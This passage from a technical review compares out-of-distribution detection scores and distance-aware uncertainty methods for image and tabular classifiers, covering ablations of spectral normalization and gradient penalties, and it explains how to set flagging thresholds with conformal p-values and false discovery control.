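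The main comparison covers 44 publicly available ImageNet networks, each tested on five OOD datasets. A smaller one covers eight networks trained on CIFAR-100. Both columns give the average share of OOD images missed:

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.1% |
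| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 38.9% | – |

Scaling improved the plain Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already varied little. A 50-layer residual network trained to pull features of the same class together accounts for more than one of the 7.6 percentage points of average gain. Its share of missed out-of-distribution inputs fell from 95.5% to 44.5%.

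The nearest-neighbour score also uses features of length 1 but does worse than Mahalanobis++, so the covariance matrix must also help. With Mahalanobis++, the best of the 44 networks still missed 17.7% of OOD images.

### Directions that a pretrained network barely uses

A general-purpose image network may have many features that a particular task never uses. The variance in those directions is close to zero, so Mahalanobis distance magnifies any noise there. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) addresses this for CLIP-type image encoders, which learn from captioned images. It keeps the weights fixed, computes centroids and a shared covariance matrix for a new set of classes, and drops the directions with the least variance. The remaining directions account for 99% of the total variance, or 95% if the variance falls off slowly from one direction to the next.

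The tests covered three encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of microscope images of breast cancer cells. On the cell images, which have three classes, the encoders' caption-based classification was only 22–32% accurate, no better than guessing. The reduced distance beat both ordinary Mahalanobis and straight-line distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A detector that drops feature directions cannot flag inputs that differ from the training data only in those directions. DDU can benefit from keeping them when OOD inputs stand out in them. For these encoders, the noise in those directions seems to be a larger problem than the inputs missed by dropping them.

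### How tight should the clusters be?

Late in training, classifiers tend towards neural collapse, in which each class's features converge on their centroid and the centroids spread out until they are equally far apart. Feature collapse is a different problem, because it concerns where the network maps OOD inputs in feature space. Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse helps OOD detection.

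Tighter clusters leave more empty space in which OOD inputs can stand out, but they help only if training moves ID features closer to the centroids by a larger factor than OOD features. If both moved ten times closer, the covariance matrix would shrink accordingly and every Mahalanobis distance would stay the same. OOD features may move closer too, because the network may tighten the clusters by discarding differences that would also have revealed OOD inputs.

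Some evidence suggests that neural collapse helps OOD detection. Haas and colleagues found in 2022 that training with features scaled to length 1 improved detection, and they linked this to collapse occurring earlier in training. Liu and Qin's NCI detector (2025) uses the geometry of neural collapse directly, by measuring how closely features align with the output layer's class weights. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), NCI had an average AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.879 for softmax confidence and 0.910 for nearest-neighbour distance. This shows that the geometry is useful for detection, but not that more collapse would be better.

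Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, argues the opposite based on an experiment with CenterLoss, a training term that pulls features towards their class centroid. Ray trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without this term, then used a small scoring network to combine the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest centroid and the softmax entropy.

| OOD data | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without |
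|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

The scoring network had trained on 5,000 other SVHN images and on random noise, so only the CIFAR-100 row tests a kind of OOD input absent from its training data. The difference in that row is 0.012, about the same as the average.

The experiment is too small to settle the question. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss had averages from 0.9209 to 0.9448, a range twice as large as the claimed effect. The single run without it beat all five, but that would happen one time in six even if CenterLoss made no difference. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5, so the clusters moved apart relative to their size. This counts against Ray's suggestion that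 CenterLoss compresses the space between them.

Ren and colleagues' DNA experiment suggests that the answer depends on the score. As training continued, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% and the relative score improved, but the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The network therefore still had the information needed to detect unknown bacteria, but the plain distance reflected it less and less. Ren and colleagues did not measure how tight the clusters were, so something other than tighter clusters may have caused the decline.

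### Why moving inputs towards a class need not help

Some detectors adjust an input's features before scoring them. Wang and Xiao (2026) show in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* why moving the features towards the nearest class can fail, even though it seems reasonable to assume that familiar inputs will fit better. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.80 to its class and an OOD image has 0.75. If the adjustment raises these to 0.85 and 0.90, both images fit their class better, but the OOD image now has the higher similarity.

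Ignoring ties, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs the adjustment corrects minus the share it spoils. In one CIFAR-10 run, the adjustment corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%, so AUROC fell by 1.60 percentage points.

In Wang and Xiao's experiment, stored training features attract the input's features, and the score is the highest similarity to any class along the way. The score can therefore never fall below its starting value. They chose the number of steps on ImageNet and then applied the same rule elsewhere, using validation images throughout:

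| ID data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.718 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.881 | 0.875 |

None of the 20,205 paths checked on the last three datasets switched to a different class, so misdirected inputs don't explain the losses. When an adjustment is very small, only pairs with nearly equal scores can change order. A separate test with small movements confirmed that these pairs matter most. The average change among the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether the AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs wrongly predicted a rise on all three datasets where the AUROC fell.

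Wang and Xiao also prove that any adjustment that changes the order of scores makes detection worse on some data. If it reverses the order of two inputs, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0 when the ID distribution contains only the first input and the OOD distribution contains only the second.

### Results on ordinary networks

Wang and Xiao also compared established scores without any such movement, on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. They used 18-layer residual networks for the CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, without any distance constraint. CTM averages the features of each class and measures the angle between an input's features and the nearest average, so it ignores the length of the input's features. Scale, which is not a distance method, rescales the features before computing an output-based score. The figures are AUROCs:

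| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.862 | 0.913 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.870 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | – | – |
| CTM | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.757 | 0.952 |
| Scale | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.965 |

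Every distance score beats softmax confidence on far-OOD inputs, by up to 0.10 AUROC on ImageNet. On near-OOD inputs, the distance scores are clearly better only on CIFAR-10, and even there the relative Mahalanobis score does worse than softmax confidence. CTM's ImageNet results vary widely between OOD datasets. Its AUROC was 0.978 on textures, compared with 0.824 for softmax confidence, but on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, its AUROC was 0.685, compared with 0.721 for softmax confidence. Scale beats the distance scores on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs for ImageNet, so distance isn't always the best signal in an ordinary network's features.

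CTM added at most about 4% to the time per image, and the relative Mahalanobis score added between 10% and 51%.

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance did about as well as DDU did when Hofman and colleagues tested DDU with a network of the same depth. The two groups trained their networks differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of DDU's distance constraint.

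## Does the distance constraint cause the improvement?

Researchers can isolate the effect of the distance constraint only by training the same network with and without it and changing nothing else. Few image experiments do this. DUQ's gradient penalty helped a lot on one pair of datasets and hardly at all on another. For spectral normalization, the best evidence that preserving distances improves uncertainty comes from tabular data, not images.

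### DUQ with and without the gradient penalty

Setting the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty to zero switches the constraint off. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. The figures after ± show the variation between repeated runs:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 94.1% | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ, no penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
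| DUQ, penalty weight 0.5 | 93.2% | 0.927 ± 0.013 |

Without the penalty, DUQ was worse than softmax at detecting house numbers, so the penalty accounts for DUQ's entire lead on this pair. The gain of 0.066 is about twice the variation between the unpenalized runs. Both versions used the same network, data and score.

This comparison shows that the penalty helped, but it can't separate the effect of preserving distances from that of ordinary regularization, which also results from limiting how fast the output can change.

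On FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues tried seven weights. They chose among them using NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, so as not to tune the method on the MNIST digits they tested it on:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | AUROC against NotMNIST | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
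| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The best penalty weight raised the AUROC against MNIST by 0.007, which is no more than the variation between runs. A weight of 0.5, which worked well on CIFAR-10, lowered it by 0.016. A single softmax network scored 0.843 on this task, so DUQ's output layer and loss account for 0.105 of its 0.112 lead, and the penalty for the rest. On CIFAR-10, the penalty contributed more than the output layer and loss.

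The difference fits van Amersfoort and colleagues' suspicion that varied classes encourage feature collapse, since pictures of cats vary more than pictures of shirts. But the two experiments also used different networks, and two pairs of datasets are too few to test the idea.

Accuracy can't be used to choose the penalty's weight, because a stronger penalty tends to lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues picked the weight at which the model's uncertainty best separated right from wrong predictions on validation images. Postels and colleagues instead picked the weight with the lowest validation loss, which was zero on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so their version of DUQ had no distance constraint. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.843, close to the 0.861 that van Amersfoort and colleagues got without the penalty. Anyone who tunes DUQ in the usual way may switch off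 the constraint without intending to.

### Comparisons that change the network as well

The DUE paper has the most striking comparison. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two older Gaussian process methods on CIFAR-10, with and without the constraint, and tested them using SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. One of these methods, GPDNN, is essentially DUE when trained with the constraint.

| Method | Wide ResNet with constraint: AUROC | Accuracy | VGG-19 without constraint: AUROC | Accuracy |
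|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPDNN | 0.958 | 95.6% | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| SV-DKL | 0.959 | 95.7% | 0.498 | 93.6% |

They conclude that the constraint is crucial, but the two columns also differ in architecture. VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections and is less accurate. A Wide ResNet with a softmax layer and no constraint scored 0.932 in the same paper, which suggests that much of DUE's lead over the VGG-19 version comes from the better network. The remaining 0.026 is the joint effect of the constraint and the Gaussian process. The comparison doesn't include a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian process but no spectral normalization, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

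SV-DKL's score of 0.498 is also odd, and it varied by only about 0.001 between runs. A model that gives nearly every image the same uncertainty scores about 0.5 regardless of its features, so the output layer may have caused the failure rather than collapsed features.

The paper's two moons test has the same weakness. The version without the constraint was confident far from the data, but it also used a fully connected network instead of a residual one.

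For DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues mainly compare softmax entropy on an ordinary Wide ResNet with feature density on a constrained one, so their results don't show how well feature density would have worked on the ordinary network. The two networks were equally accurate and well calibrated on CIFAR-10, so spectral normalization did no visible harm. Their Dirty-MNIST test can't isolate the constraint's effect either.

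Distance scores on ordinary networks give a rough idea of what is possible without the constraint. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) tested such scores on an 18-layer residual network trained normally on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.887 on near-OOD images and 0.934 on far-OOD ones, again close to Hofman and colleagues' results for DDU. Mahalanobis distance, which is more similar to DDU's density, scored only 0.820 and 0.920 in the same test. Switching distance scores on identical features therefore changed the near-OOD result by 0.067, as much as the gradient penalty changed DUQ's result on SVHN.

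### Stronger and weaker constraints

If the constraint improves uncertainty estimates, strengthening it should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST with a range of settings and rotating the test digits by up to 180 degrees in steps of 20.

Their measure is whether the uncertainty sorts right predictions from wrong ones. They rank all predictions from least to most uncertain, compute the accuracy above each cut-off, and compare the result with a random ranking and a perfect one. Random ranking scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1. They then correlated this score with the strength of each method's regularization:

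| Method | Setting | Stronger regularization means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | weight of the gradient penalty | a larger setting | −0.83 |
| DDU | bound on the spectral norm | a smaller setting | −0.30 |
| SNGP | bound on the spectral norm | a smaller setting | 0.58 |
| MIR | weight of a reconstruction loss | a larger setting | 0.76 |

MIR isn't a distance-aware method. It discourages collapse by training the network to reconstruct its input from its features.

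For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates. The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous, because smaller settings mean a stronger constraint and the published table doesn't indicate whether the researchers reversed the signs to account for this. If they correlated the raw settings, a stronger constraint went with slightly better uncertainty estimates for DDU and worse ones for SNGP. If they reversed the signs, the opposite is true. Either way, the same constraint went with better results in one method and worse in the other.

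The experiment is not a good test of the theory behind spectral normalization. Postels and colleagues describe a network of three fully connected layers of 100 units and mention no residual connections. In the theory, those connections limit how much a network can shrink the distances between inputs. The test also concerns wrong predictions on distorted digits, and rotation can change which digit an image shows. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, but the test counts 9 as an error.

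They report similar findings for FashionMNIST and for OOD detection, and suggest that the constraint has little effect because straight-line distance between images means little. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the constraint should work better on data with meaningful straight-line distances.

### Distance preservation or ordinary regularization?

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested spectral normalization on such data and compared it with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The image experiments lack this control. Both methods keep weights small, so if they improve the uncertainty estimates equally, the benefit does not come from constraining distances.

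The inputs came from 13 real tables, such as chemical measurements of wines, and the target values came from random functions of a known kind. This made it possible to compute which functions were still plausible given the training data. The true epistemic uncertainty at an input is how much those functions disagree there. Each method's score is the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true values.

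They trained each of eight neural methods in three versions:

1. A plain residual network, tuned as usual.
2. The same kind of network with spectral normalization on every layer and a tuned bound between 0.5 and 3.
3. The same kind of network without spectral normalization but with weight decay between 0.01 and 1, where the usual range ends at 0.01.

They retuned all the other settings for the second and third versions. They measured how well a network preserved distances by drawing 20,000 pairs of inputs, keeping the closest quarter, and computing the rank correlation between their distances in input space and in feature space.

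The table gives changes relative to the plain network for six of the methods. SN is spectral normalization and WD is weight decay. The last two columns give the prediction error as a share of the plain network's:

| Method | Distance preservation: SN | WD | Match with true uncertainty: SN | WD | Error: SN | WD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | +0.172 | +0.021 | +0.077 | +0.033 | 48% | 70% |
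| Laplace with a prior on functions | +0.155 | −0.013 | +0.092 | +0.041 | 38% | 64% |
| Second network that predicts errors | +0.345 | +0.012 | +0.258 | +0.023 | 44% | 91% |
| Evidential network | +0.184 | −0.024 | +0.154 | +0.035 | 48% | 78% |
| MC dropout | +0.244 | +0.045 | −0.002 | −0.023 | 83% | 93% |
| Deep ensemble | +0.179 | +0.025 | −0.021 | −0.025 | 78% | 93% |

The first four methods compute uncertainty from the features of a single network, as the distance-aware classifiers do. Spectral normalization improved all four, and weight decay improved them at most about half as much. Dropout and the ensemble, which compute uncertainty from disagreement between several predictions, did not improve, even though their networks preserved distances better. A method that samples several networks from one training run got worse.

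Wizgall and colleagues then used regression to test whether distance preservation explains the gains, and found that it does for the two Laplace methods. Once the regression accounted for changes in preservation, prediction error and depth, it no longer mattered whether a network had spectral normalization or weight decay. Among the networks with spectral normalization alone, those whose preservation rose more also gained more. The other two single-network methods showed no such relation, although they had the largest gains in the table.

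Weight decay was not a perfect control either, because it reduced prediction error much less than spectral normalization, which more than halved the error of all four single-network methods. Better predictions explained a smaller part of the Laplace methods' gains. The regression adjusts for prediction error, but the researchers couldn't assign distance preservation at random, so something else that changed with it may have caused the improvement.

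Deeper plain networks preserved distances less well (correlation −0.57). The two Laplace methods also gained more from spectral normalization when their plain networks were deep. The networks had at most four residual blocks, so Wizgall and colleagues suggest that the constraint might matter more in larger ones. However, the theoretical guarantee gets looser with every block.

One of their experiments measures OOD detection with and without the constraint. They trained on eleven chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as the OOD data. Spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the Laplace approximation from 0.933 to 0.982, and that of the version with a prior on functions from 0.950 to 0.976. Mahalanobis distance on the raw measurements, without a network, also scored 0.982. The constraint helped the network recover information already in the input distances, but added nothing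 to it.

The constraint should have this effect, and it is enough for the wine data, which has only eleven measurements per wine. For photographs, pixel distances contain less useful information to recover, and the network has to discard dimensions, which the wine network doesn't.

### Adding spectral normalization to a small image network

Gillis and Spadon ran a stepwise test on images. They trained a small convolutional network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, then added spectral normalization, and then residual connections as well. They used the other five classes as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data.

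They froze each network and compared three scores computed from its features. The first, orthonormal certificates, is the closest to a distance. It finds 32 directions in feature space along which the training features hardly vary, and measures how far an input extends in those directions. The other two scores place 32 output layers on the same features and measure how much their outputs differ. One keeps the layers' weights different, and the other their activations.

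| Score and OOD data | Plain | With SN | With SN and residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates, near | 0.456 | 0.473 | 0.505 |
| Certificates, far | 0.305 | 0.315 | 0.202 |
| Different weights, near | 0.637 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| Different weights, far | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.737 |
| Different activations, near | 0.577 | 0.593 | 0.632 |
| Different activations, far | 0.544 | 0.576 | 0.628 |
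| Accuracy on the five classes | 80.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

Spectral normalization alone made little difference, and its changes on the far-OOD data were no larger than the variation between runs. The two disagreement scores improved clearly only with residual connections. The theory predicts this pattern, since spectral normalization needs residual connections to prevent collapse. But residual connections also make a network easier to train, and accuracy rose along with detection. A version with residual connections and no spectral normalization would distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

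The certificates score got worse on house numbers as the constraint became more complete. An AUROC of 0.202 means the score usually ranks a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 image. Reversing the score would give 0.798, so the features distinguish the two, and collapse can't be the main problem. Gillis and Spadon trace the failure to feature length, as Müller and Hein did for the Mahalanobis distance. In a separate test on the plain network, dividing by feature length raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.446 to 0.624 and the far-OOD AUROC from 0.218 to 0.511.

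Gillis and Spadon also tested smoothness without spectral normalization. They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its prediction when someone changes the pixels slightly, and so strongly limits how far a small change can move the output. Three Wide ResNets trained this way on CIFAR-10 were worse at detecting SVHN than a standard one. The AUROC of the certificates fell from 0.839 to between 0.509 and 0.622, and the AUROC of the output layers with different weights fell from 0.922 to between 0.836 and 0.875. Accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to between 87.4% and 89.7%. Gillis and Spadon conclude that the quality of the features matters more than smoothness. Adversarial training doesn't limit how much the network shrinks distances between inputs, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from such a limit.

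### Single-pass methods against ensembles

Even if the source of the improvement is unclear, a finished method may still be useful. Independent groups have found that its performance depends heavily on the network and the data. Postels and colleagues trained their own versions of several methods, with five runs of each, and compared them with MC dropout and an ensemble of ten. The table gives the AUROC, with the ID dataset first:

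| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| DUQ (no penalty) | 0.843 | 0.766 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.809 | 0.764 |
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.978 | 0.755 |

SNGP came close to the ensemble on the first pair, beat it on the next two and did worse on the last. DDU was the worst method with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, although Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.979 and 0.913 with it on the same two pairs. One likely reason is that Postels and colleagues' DDU network was less accurate, classifying 88.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly compared with 96.0% for Mukhoti and colleagues' network. Postels and colleagues' ensemble also did much worse against CIFAR-100, scoring 0.758 compared with 0.921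 for Mukhoti and colleagues' five-member ensemble. For DDU on SVHN, the difference between the two groups' results is almost five times the effect of DUQ's penalty.

DCU had the highest AUROC on three of the four pairs, although it has no bi-Lipschitz constraint. It first trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image, which forces the features to retain details that distinguish individual images. It then fits one Gaussian per class, as DDU does. The extra training takes a lot of compute. The result shows that a network can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones without preserving pixel distances.

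The constraint also slows training. Postels and colleagues measured 1.14 milliseconds of training time per image for a softmax network, 2.26 for DDU and DUE, 2.47 for SNGP and 3.68 for DUQ. Since DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier, most of its extra time presumably comes from spectral normalization. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had found DUE only about 4% slower to train than softmax, so the overhead depends on the implementation. At inference, the single-pass methods took between 0.35 and 0.49 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for softmax and 5.17 for ten passes of MC dropout.

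Single-pass methods match ensembles when the networks are accurate and CIFAR-10 is the ID data, as DDU did in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests and in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark. But DDU fell far behind on near-OOD images for ImageNet. SNGP's results are uneven even within one paper. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, SNGP scored 0.857 against SVHN, above the ensemble's 0.795. Against Tiny ImageNet it scored 0.789, below both the ensemble (0.830) and an ordinary softmax network (0.815).

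Wizgall and colleagues' wine experiment gives one possible reason why near-OOD inputs are harder to detect. Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, and a version of SNGP for regression detected them slightly better than an ensemble (AUROC 0.976 vs. 0.968). The researchers then selected red and white wines that lay equally far from the white training wines, 134 of each on average. Their combination of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide together with high acidity, still distinguished the red wines from the white ones.

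| Score | All wines | Wines at equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Laplace approximation with SN | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on labelled red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The ensemble did best among the methods trained only on white wines, though it was far behind the classifier trained on both. Where Wizgall and colleagues could compute the true epistemic uncertainty exactly, it averaged 36% higher for the selected red wines than for the selected white ones. The ensemble's median uncertainty was 49% higher for the red wines, while SNGP's was 15% lower. But SNGP followed the true uncertainty more closely than the ensemble did within the white-wine data. This is one small dataset, but it shows that inputs can be unfamiliar without being far from the training data, and that separately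 trained networks may disagree about them even when a distance score doesn't flag them.

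## What a flag tells the user: thresholds, rare anomalies and wrong predictions

The system flags an input when its uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to set. AUROC doesn't help choose the threshold, because it summarizes performance across all of them. The threshold determines how often the system raises a false alarm, but how often a flag is right also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Even when an input is correctly flagged as OOD, the model's prediction for it can be correct.

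### Setting a threshold from ID data

Users rarely have examples of the OOD inputs they will encounter, but they usually have plenty of ID inputs. They can score ID inputs held out of training and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. If 95% of the held-out inputs score below 0.62, a threshold of 0.62 will flag about 5% of new ID inputs, but the share of OOD inputs it will flag remains unknown.

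For DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the training set itself, at the "99% quantile" of the density. They presumably mean the density that 99% of the training inputs exceed, since a threshold at the literal 99% quantile would flag 99% of them. Their pseudocode also reverses the comparison, so copying it would flag the most familiar inputs.

Setting the threshold on training inputs is risky because both the network and the Gaussians were fitted to them. New ID inputs tend to have lower densities, so a threshold that flags 1% of training inputs will flag more than 1% of new ID inputs. The excess could be large when a class has fewer training examples than the network has features, as with CIFAR-100, because new images then vary in directions that the class's training images don't.

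Papers often report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) defines this as the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. Setting that threshold requires OOD samples, so the rate measures how a detector performs on a benchmark but doesn't give a user a threshold to apply. Other papers, such as Müller and Hein's, fix the share of accepted ID inputs at 95% and report how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

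The two figures can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 0.81. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs misses 43% of OOD inputs, while a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs also flags 90% of ID inputs.

### Conformal p-values

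A percentile from a small sample is only an estimate. Conformal p-values correct for the sample size. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, the user needs $n$ held-out ID inputs with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$, where higher means more unusual,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out inputs with } s_i \ge s(x)}{n+1}.$$

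If two of 99 held-out images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. A system that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this image. If the new image is ID, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being flagged. This 5% rate holds for any score and any network, as long as new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

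With $n$ held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For ten images that is about 0.09, so a system with a cut-off of 0.05 could never flag anything.

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets a user might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees weak for this reason, and Bates and colleagues point out that an average gives little reassurance to a company with only one dataset. The true false-alarm rate varies from one held-out set to another. At cut-off $\alpha$, it follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. Novello and colleagues checked this by splitting 530,000 spare SVHN images into 53 sets of 10,000, using each set in turn to compute p-values, and measuring the false-alarm rate on the rest. The 53 rates scattered around the 10% target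 as the formula predicts.

The formula shows how much a user can lose to an unlucky sample. The table is for a target of 5%:

| Held-out inputs | Average false-alarm rate | Rate that one set in 20 exceeds | Cut-off that keeps 19 sets in 20 within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 0.046 |

The last column uses the method from *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), which searches for a stricter cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit with a chosen probability. With 100 held-out inputs, the user has to lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.02 and so will catch fewer OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with a similar guarantee for all cut-offs at once, which also reduces detection somewhat.

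Test results have the same problem, since an AUROC from a finite test set can be too high by luck. Novello and colleagues propose a deliberately pessimistic corrected AUROC for certifying safety-critical systems.

Converting scores to p-values doesn't improve the score itself, because it leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, apart from ties. If the score ranks house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, the p-values will too.

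P-values computed from the same held-out set are also not independent, which matters when a user wants to know whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set.

### When OOD inputs are rare

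Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 90% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

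| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct flags per 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 70% | 6,300 | 150 | 98% |

The last row roughly matches the bacterial DNA data mentioned earlier. The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row.

When OOD inputs are rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the false-alarm rate is 5%, even a detector that caught every OOD input would be right in only 17% of its flags. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.9%, a detector that caught 90% of OOD inputs would be right in half of its flags.

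Bates and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Their example is a bank that pays someone to review every transaction its system marks as suspicious. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ even though the p-values are computed from the same held-out set. The guarantee holds on average over such sets. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the proof doesn't cover p-values from several scores of the same input.

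The procedure misses more OOD inputs. Suppose that ID and OOD scores in the example follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the user wants at most 10% of flags to be wrong. The procedure would then flag about 33 OOD inputs and 4 ID inputs, catching a third of the OOD inputs instead of 90%. Its cut-off would be about 0.0004, and reaching it takes nearly 3,000 held-out inputs. The procedure also needs a batch of inputs, so it suits a nightly review of transactions better than a car that must react to each image.

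### Choosing settings without seeing the OOD data

Choosing a method's settings raises the same difficulty as choosing the threshold, because tuning them on the test's OOD data would rely on information that isn't available in use. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had to choose two such settings for DUQ: the kernel's length scale and the weight of the gradient penalty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale by validation accuracy, with the penalty switched off. This assumes that the length scale that classifies best also makes the kernel value fall at the right distance from the data, and that it remains suitable once the penalty is on. They acknowledge that it may not be the best choice for OOD detection. Their two moons experiment gives reason to doubt it, because the length scale had to be small for the uncertainty to look right, while accuracy was the same for all values.

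Accuracy can't determine the penalty weight, so for FashionMNIST, Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the printed letters of NotMNIST as practice OOD data. This assumes that a setting that works on the practice data also works on the inputs the system will receive. Weights of 0.05 and 0.5 had the same AUROC on NotMNIST, although the larger weight did worse on the MNIST digits. The practice data therefore ruled out a weight of zero but couldn't be used to distinguish a good weight from a harmful one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also warn that suitable practice data often doesn't exist, for example for a medical scan that shows a new disease.

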